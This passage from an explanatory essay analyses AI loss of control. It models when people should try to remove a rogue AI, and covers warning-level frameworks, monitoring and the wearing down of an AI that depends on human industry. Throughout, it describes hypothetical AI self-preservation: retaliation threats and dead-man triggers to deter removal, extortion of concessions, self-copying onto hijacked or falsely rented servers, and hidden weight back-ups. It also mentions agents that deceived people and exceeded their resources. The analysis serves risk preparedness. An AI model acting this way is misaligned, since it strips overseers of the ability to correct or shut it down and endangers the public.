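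This reason for restraint disappears if the AI expects to be removed anyway. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about legal penalties, which cannot deter an AI that already expects people to destroy it. Such an AI would lose nothing by retaliating, but it might also gain nothing unless the attack could still stop the removal or served its aims in some other way. To make a threat to retaliate more believable, it could arrange in advance for an attack to begin automatically if its copies stopped running, though no AI is known to have done this.

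The threat of retaliation may deter people even if they think the AI is probably bluffing. Suppose an attempt to regain control has a benefit of 50 and would do 30 in harm without retaliation. A 5% chance of retaliation that does 500 in harm adds 25 to the expected harm, for a total of 55, so the attempt is not worthwhile. A 90% chance of a smaller attack that does 10 in harm adds only 9, so the attempt is still worthwhile. To go ahead despite the larger threat, people would need to be confident that the chance of retaliation was below 4%, but nobody could reliably tell 3% from 5% for an event that has never happened.

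The AI's dependence on human industry therefore makes a catastrophe less likely, but ignoring the threat would still be unsafe. Taking away the AI's access to the weapon would be more useful than arguing about whether the AI would use it.

### What happens if people give in

Yielding to a threat could invite further demands. In the example at the start, leaving the AI in place meant a loss of 100, while trying to remove it cost 54 and avoided an expected loss of 50. Removal would become worthwhile only if the AI's demands raised that loss of 100 above 108, so a cautious AI would keep it just below that level.

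The AI could demand more if people made a concession that increased its power. Suppose they let it take over a drone factory, and this raised the chance of retaliation from 0.4 to 0.5. The attempt to remove the AI would then cost 60, and people would accept a loss of up to 120 before trying it. Each such concession would let the AI make a larger demand. Concessions that don't strengthen the AI are safer, but there may be few of them, since money and compute could both help it obtain weapons.

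Refusing every demand is also risky. If the AI asked for something minor and people responded by attacking, they could start a war that did far more harm than the concession. They might instead offer something they could take back, such as computing time supplied one day at a time. The AI would have a reason to keep its side of the bargain each day, and people would not have to trust a promise about the distant future.

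If a government yielded, other AI systems, or the people who control them, could also learn that threats work. The government would have to weigh that risk in its decision, though it could not know how many later threats yielding would encourage.

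## When loss of control becomes irreversible

Loss of control can be irreversible in three ways, which correspond to the three reasons an AI might stay. It is physically irreversible if no method could ever remove the AI, practically irreversible if every method that works would cost too much, and politically irreversible if those who must act never agree.

An AI can move from one of these categories to another. Gruetzemacher proposes using security engineering to make otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though still extremely costly. For example, robots could have a hardware check that stops them working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission. Power stations could have a physical shutdown that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them could require two people. Delay can make recovery more costly, and eventually impossible. If governments spend a year arguing over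 who should pay for a removal, the AI may spread to machines that are too costly to switch off. If it later runs its own robots and power stations, governments may have no way to switch it off.

### How long control must be lost

Definitions of loss of control, such as the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), do not give a length of time.

Whether the chance of recovery is shrinking is a better test of irreversibility than a fixed number of years. Suppose people have a 5% chance of regaining control in the first year. If the chance stays at 5% every year, they will almost certainly succeed eventually, after 20 years on average. If it falls by a tenth of its value each year as the AI becomes harder to dislodge, there is about a 60% chance that they never succeed. People living through the first few years could not easily tell which case they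 were in.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use a much stricter standard, because they ask what a catastrophe does to humanity's whole future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. The latter includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches a mature level of technology, and futures in which it reaches that level in a way that is irreparably bad. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) distinguishes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. On either account, fifty years under a rogue AI that eventually broke down would be a disaster, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

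Both accounts also imply that people can regain control of an AI and still suffer a permanent loss. Suppose they remove the AI by cutting off power worldwide for two years, and the survivors can never rebuild an industrial society. Ord would call this an unrecoverable collapse, and Bostrom would call it permanent stagnation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people can lose control through the disruption an AI causes, even if the AI never gains control itself.

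A reset would have to be extraordinarily destructive to have this result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as people keep or restore enough capacity for a viable future. In the crop study described earlier, farms without industry still produced more than half their usual yields on average, which would give many survivors a basis for rebuilding. The deaths caused by the reset would be permanent whether or not society recovered.

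Philosophers also disagree about what has to be lost. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value. Suppose a reset cut humanity's chance of a good future from 90% to 10%. Humanity would keep some of its potential, because a good future would still be possible, but the expected value of the future would fall by almost nine-tenths. A government deciding whether to order the reset should care about that fall even if recovery remained possible.

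Gruetzemacher argues that restoring the infrastructure is not enough if doing so concentrates power or removes people's ability to change course. If a government took over every network to fight an AI and never gave them back, people might end up in something like Ord's dystopia even if they escaped the AI.

### Why delay raises the price

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape in which a capable AI already operates independently but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. Once it has spare hardware elsewhere, removing it is less likely to succeed and more likely to disrupt lawful users. But people know least about the danger at the start, when acting would be easiest.

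The comparison used so far, in which removal is worthwhile if q × L exceeds C, assumes that the AI is dangerous. If people are unsure, let p be the chance they give to its being dangerous. Acting then pays only if

p × q × L > C.

Suppose L, the loss if a dangerous AI stays, is 100, and people consider removal at three dates.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the AI is dangerous (p) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
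| Chance that removal succeeds (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Removal cost (C) | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| Expected benefit (p × q × L) | 4.5 | 25 | 19 |
| Expected benefit if the danger were certain (q × L) | 90 | 50 | 20 |

Acting never looks worthwhile, because the expected benefit is always less than the cost. Yet if the AI is dangerous, removing it early would have prevented an expected loss of 90 at a cost of 5. By the late date, an attempt would not be justified even if people were certain of the danger, because it would cost 60 and avoid an expected loss of 20.

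Nobody in this example makes an obvious mistake. If p is 0.05, 19 out of 20 such AIs are harmless, and removing all 20 early would cost 100 to prevent an expected loss of 90. But the early decision is close, and early removal would be worthwhile if the loss were 120 instead of 100, or if people put the chance of danger at 6% instead of 5%.

The example assumes that evidence arrives slowly while q falls and C rises quickly. Its conclusion doesn't hold if q stays high. With q still at 0.9, the expected benefit would be 45 at the middle date and about 86 at the late date, well above the costs of 30 and 60. q could stay high for an agent that rents its model from a single company, because the company can cut it off later almost as easily as now. The example also leaves out retaliation, which would make late action even less attractive, and any harm already done by the late date, which removal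 could no longer prevent.

Good early evidence would be very valuable. Without a test, people do nothing at the early date and face an expected loss of 5. With a perfect test, they would remove the AI only if it was dangerous, which has a 5% chance. In that case they would lose 5 from the removal and still have a 10% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 15. Their overall expected loss would therefore be 0.75, and the test would be worth up to 4.25, nearly as much as the loss from removal.

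### Warning signs and emergency plans

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and drifting away from safe behaviour. Five warning levels above a baseline of zero describe how widespread and serious the evidence is.

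| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 (low) | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across different uses, or at least two indicators together |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
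| 5 (emergency) | Control measures have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 4, according to the report, they may be unable to make the system safe again without destructive measures. The *Q&A* also warns that systems at Level 4 may already be in wide use and may act too fast for people to contain them.

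The levels are a poor guide to reversibility, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face deceived people, went beyond their permitted resources and did harm, which arguably fits much of Level 4's description. Yet they depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. A few copies running quietly on unknown machines might be much harder to remove, even if they caused no incident that would raise the level.

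Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. In the three-date example, a 5% chance that the AI was dangerous did not quite justify removing it, but would justify spending a good deal to find out whether it was.

Someone also has to decide in advance how to respond to a warning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no agreement on which signs give the best warning and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relied mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few independent checks, although a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. The researchers recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria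 for detection, that developers rehearse how to escalate their response, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting.

Outsiders can do some of the monitoring. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting loss of control from public information and identified 12 kinds of evidence. One of the easiest to collect is user-shared conversations in which an AI manipulated the user or disobeyed instructions. A monitoring project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of real incidents this way. Another useful sign is an AI doing far more work than its task requires. The researchers think the most reliable place to look is network traffic to the companies that run leading models, because few companies handle it and a capable agent has to send them every step of its reasoning.

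An AI copying itself across computer networks would be harder to detect. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chances of detection as low unless regulators provide access to private data. A rogue AI that ran its own weights on hijacked machines would send no traffic to a model provider. The researchers acknowledge that public information alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They also could not check their methods against a confirmed case, because there had not been one.

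More sensitive monitoring would also cause more false alarms. Suppose 5% of AIs are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 AIs, it flags 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged AI has about a 32% chance of being dangerous. At the early date, acting on an alarm has an expected benefit of about 29 and causes a harm of 5, so people should act even though about two alarms in three are false. They should not act if the only available response would cause a harm of 30. An emergency plan therefore needs several thresholds, with stronger evidence required for more harmful responses.

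False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Stix and colleagues worry that unclear definitions will lead to "crying wolf" and make people see loss of control as remote and speculative. Officials who had twice shut down a data centre over false alarms might demand much stronger evidence the third time, when a dangerous AI really was spreading. They could reduce this problem by starting with a minimally disruptive, reversible step, such as pausing one agent while they investigated.

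### How dependence makes an AI harder to switch off

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to put more capable AI systems into critical uses with wider permissions. They think this will eventually lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance, so a society in this state would probably lose control sooner or later. To avoid this, it would have to keep its safeguards working for as long as it used such systems.

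This argument is less convincing for malfunctions than for misalignment. Stix and colleagues give the example of early language models that explained the word "distribute" when asked about a rare string of letters. A system that failed like this while running a power grid could do great harm, but it would not hide or fight back when engineers came to replace it. Permanent loss of control would be more likely if the failure also made the system resist replacement, or if people could not manage without it.

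The same process that gave an AI so much access could also leave people unable to manage without it. As more organisations let go of the staff who could take over from AI, C rises even if the AI does nothing to defend itself. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme case "slow capture", in which people depend on AI in many sectors, lose the skills to replace it and let their oversight weaken over several years. Bollinger and colleagues report a similar pattern with individual agents. As an agent proves useful, its operators check its work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

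Dependence on AI is not permanent in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate decisions to AI may still have the authority to take them back, and other ways to get the work done. They treat the loss of control as permanent only when there is no realistic way to regain it.

A mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests how loss of control could become irreversible. In the model, people relearn a skill more slowly the less of it they have left. For example, if practice increased a skill by half each year, getting from 50% of the original level to 75% would take one year, but getting from 1% to 75% would take more than ten. The paper recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI. In the model, when AI is highly capable, doing a fifth of tasks this way (equivalent to one day in a five-day week) preserves 92% more human ability than doing none.

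The paper acknowledges that existing evidence supports its rates of skill loss but not its prediction of sudden, irreversible thresholds. People can also relearn some skills from manuals or retired workers, so recovery may be easier than the model implies. But relearning could take years, and people trying to remove a rogue AI in an emergency would have much less time.

### Could people wear a rogue AI down?

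The best reason to doubt that people could permanently lose control of AI is that it needs them to keep it running. Its chips fail, its buildings need repairs, and people run the power stations that supply it. According to the blog post *The Silicon Leash*, all advanced chips depend on machines that only one company makes, with the help of more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses these machines costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities needed to survive and grow without people. People might therefore be able to avoid a reset by denying the AI new hardware, removing copies as they found them, and waiting.

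Suppose a rogue AI has 10,000 running copies, cannot replace its hardware, and loses a tenth of it to breakdowns each year. About 1,200 copies would remain after 20 years, and one after about 87 years. If people also found and removed 30% of the surviving copies each year, they would get down to one in about 20 years, without needing to find almost every copy in a single search. Delay would then help people instead of the AI, unlike in the three-date example.

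Robots could eventually remove this advantage by repairing the AI's hardware and making new chips. Nobody has shown that AI systems can do this, and forecasts differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

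Lee argues that robots still have clumsy hands and break down too often, and that chip workers have practical knowledge that isn't in textbooks. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, and expects companies to automate chip production because it would be profitable. If Lee is right, a 20-year campaign to wear down the AI would probably finish before robots could save it, but if Cotra is right, they might save it halfway through. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would be most vulnerable to attack while it was building its robots, and that it would struggle to hide an industry on the scale of the world economy.

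Willing people could keep an AI running before such robots exist. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before it can run fully automated factories, because directing workers requires only better thinking. Lee agrees that people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions at least a decade before robots could replace them cost-effectively. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems also takes tens of millions. She adds that if robots reduced the number to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group of people who helped it willingly or under threat.

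These numbers are for sustaining a whole population of AI systems and the industries behind it. An AI running as a few dozen copies could rent servers under a false name, and the people who maintained and powered those servers would unknowingly help it. To cut it off, the server companies would have to work out which customer it was or stop serving everyone. An AI surviving this way would not need robots or a large group of loyal helpers, though there is no public record of one doing so against its developer's wishes.

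Small models would make it even harder to keep the AI from getting hardware. If copies ran on television boxes and home computers, every replacement people bought would give the copies another machine to run on. These devices can run small models, but no model is known to have spread across them and kept itself running. Such small models might also be too weak to do enough harm to justify a 20-year campaign.

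Hidden back-ups would not wear out along with the running copies. An AI that could get its weights out could store them on a drive without any further technical advance. However, no one has yet shown that an AI could hide a back-up and arrange for it to start again years later. Drives eventually fail, so someone would also have to copy the files to new ones. Lawful users of an open-weight model might do this for their own reasons.

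Even if wearing an AI down would work, the harm done in the meantime could be too great. An AI that did 5 units of harm each year would do 100 over a 20-year campaign, as much as the whole loss in the three-date example. Governments would have to keep restricting its access to chips through several elections, and one country that sold it new hardware could undo years of progress. An AI with weapons might also use them before it lost too many copies to carry out its threats.
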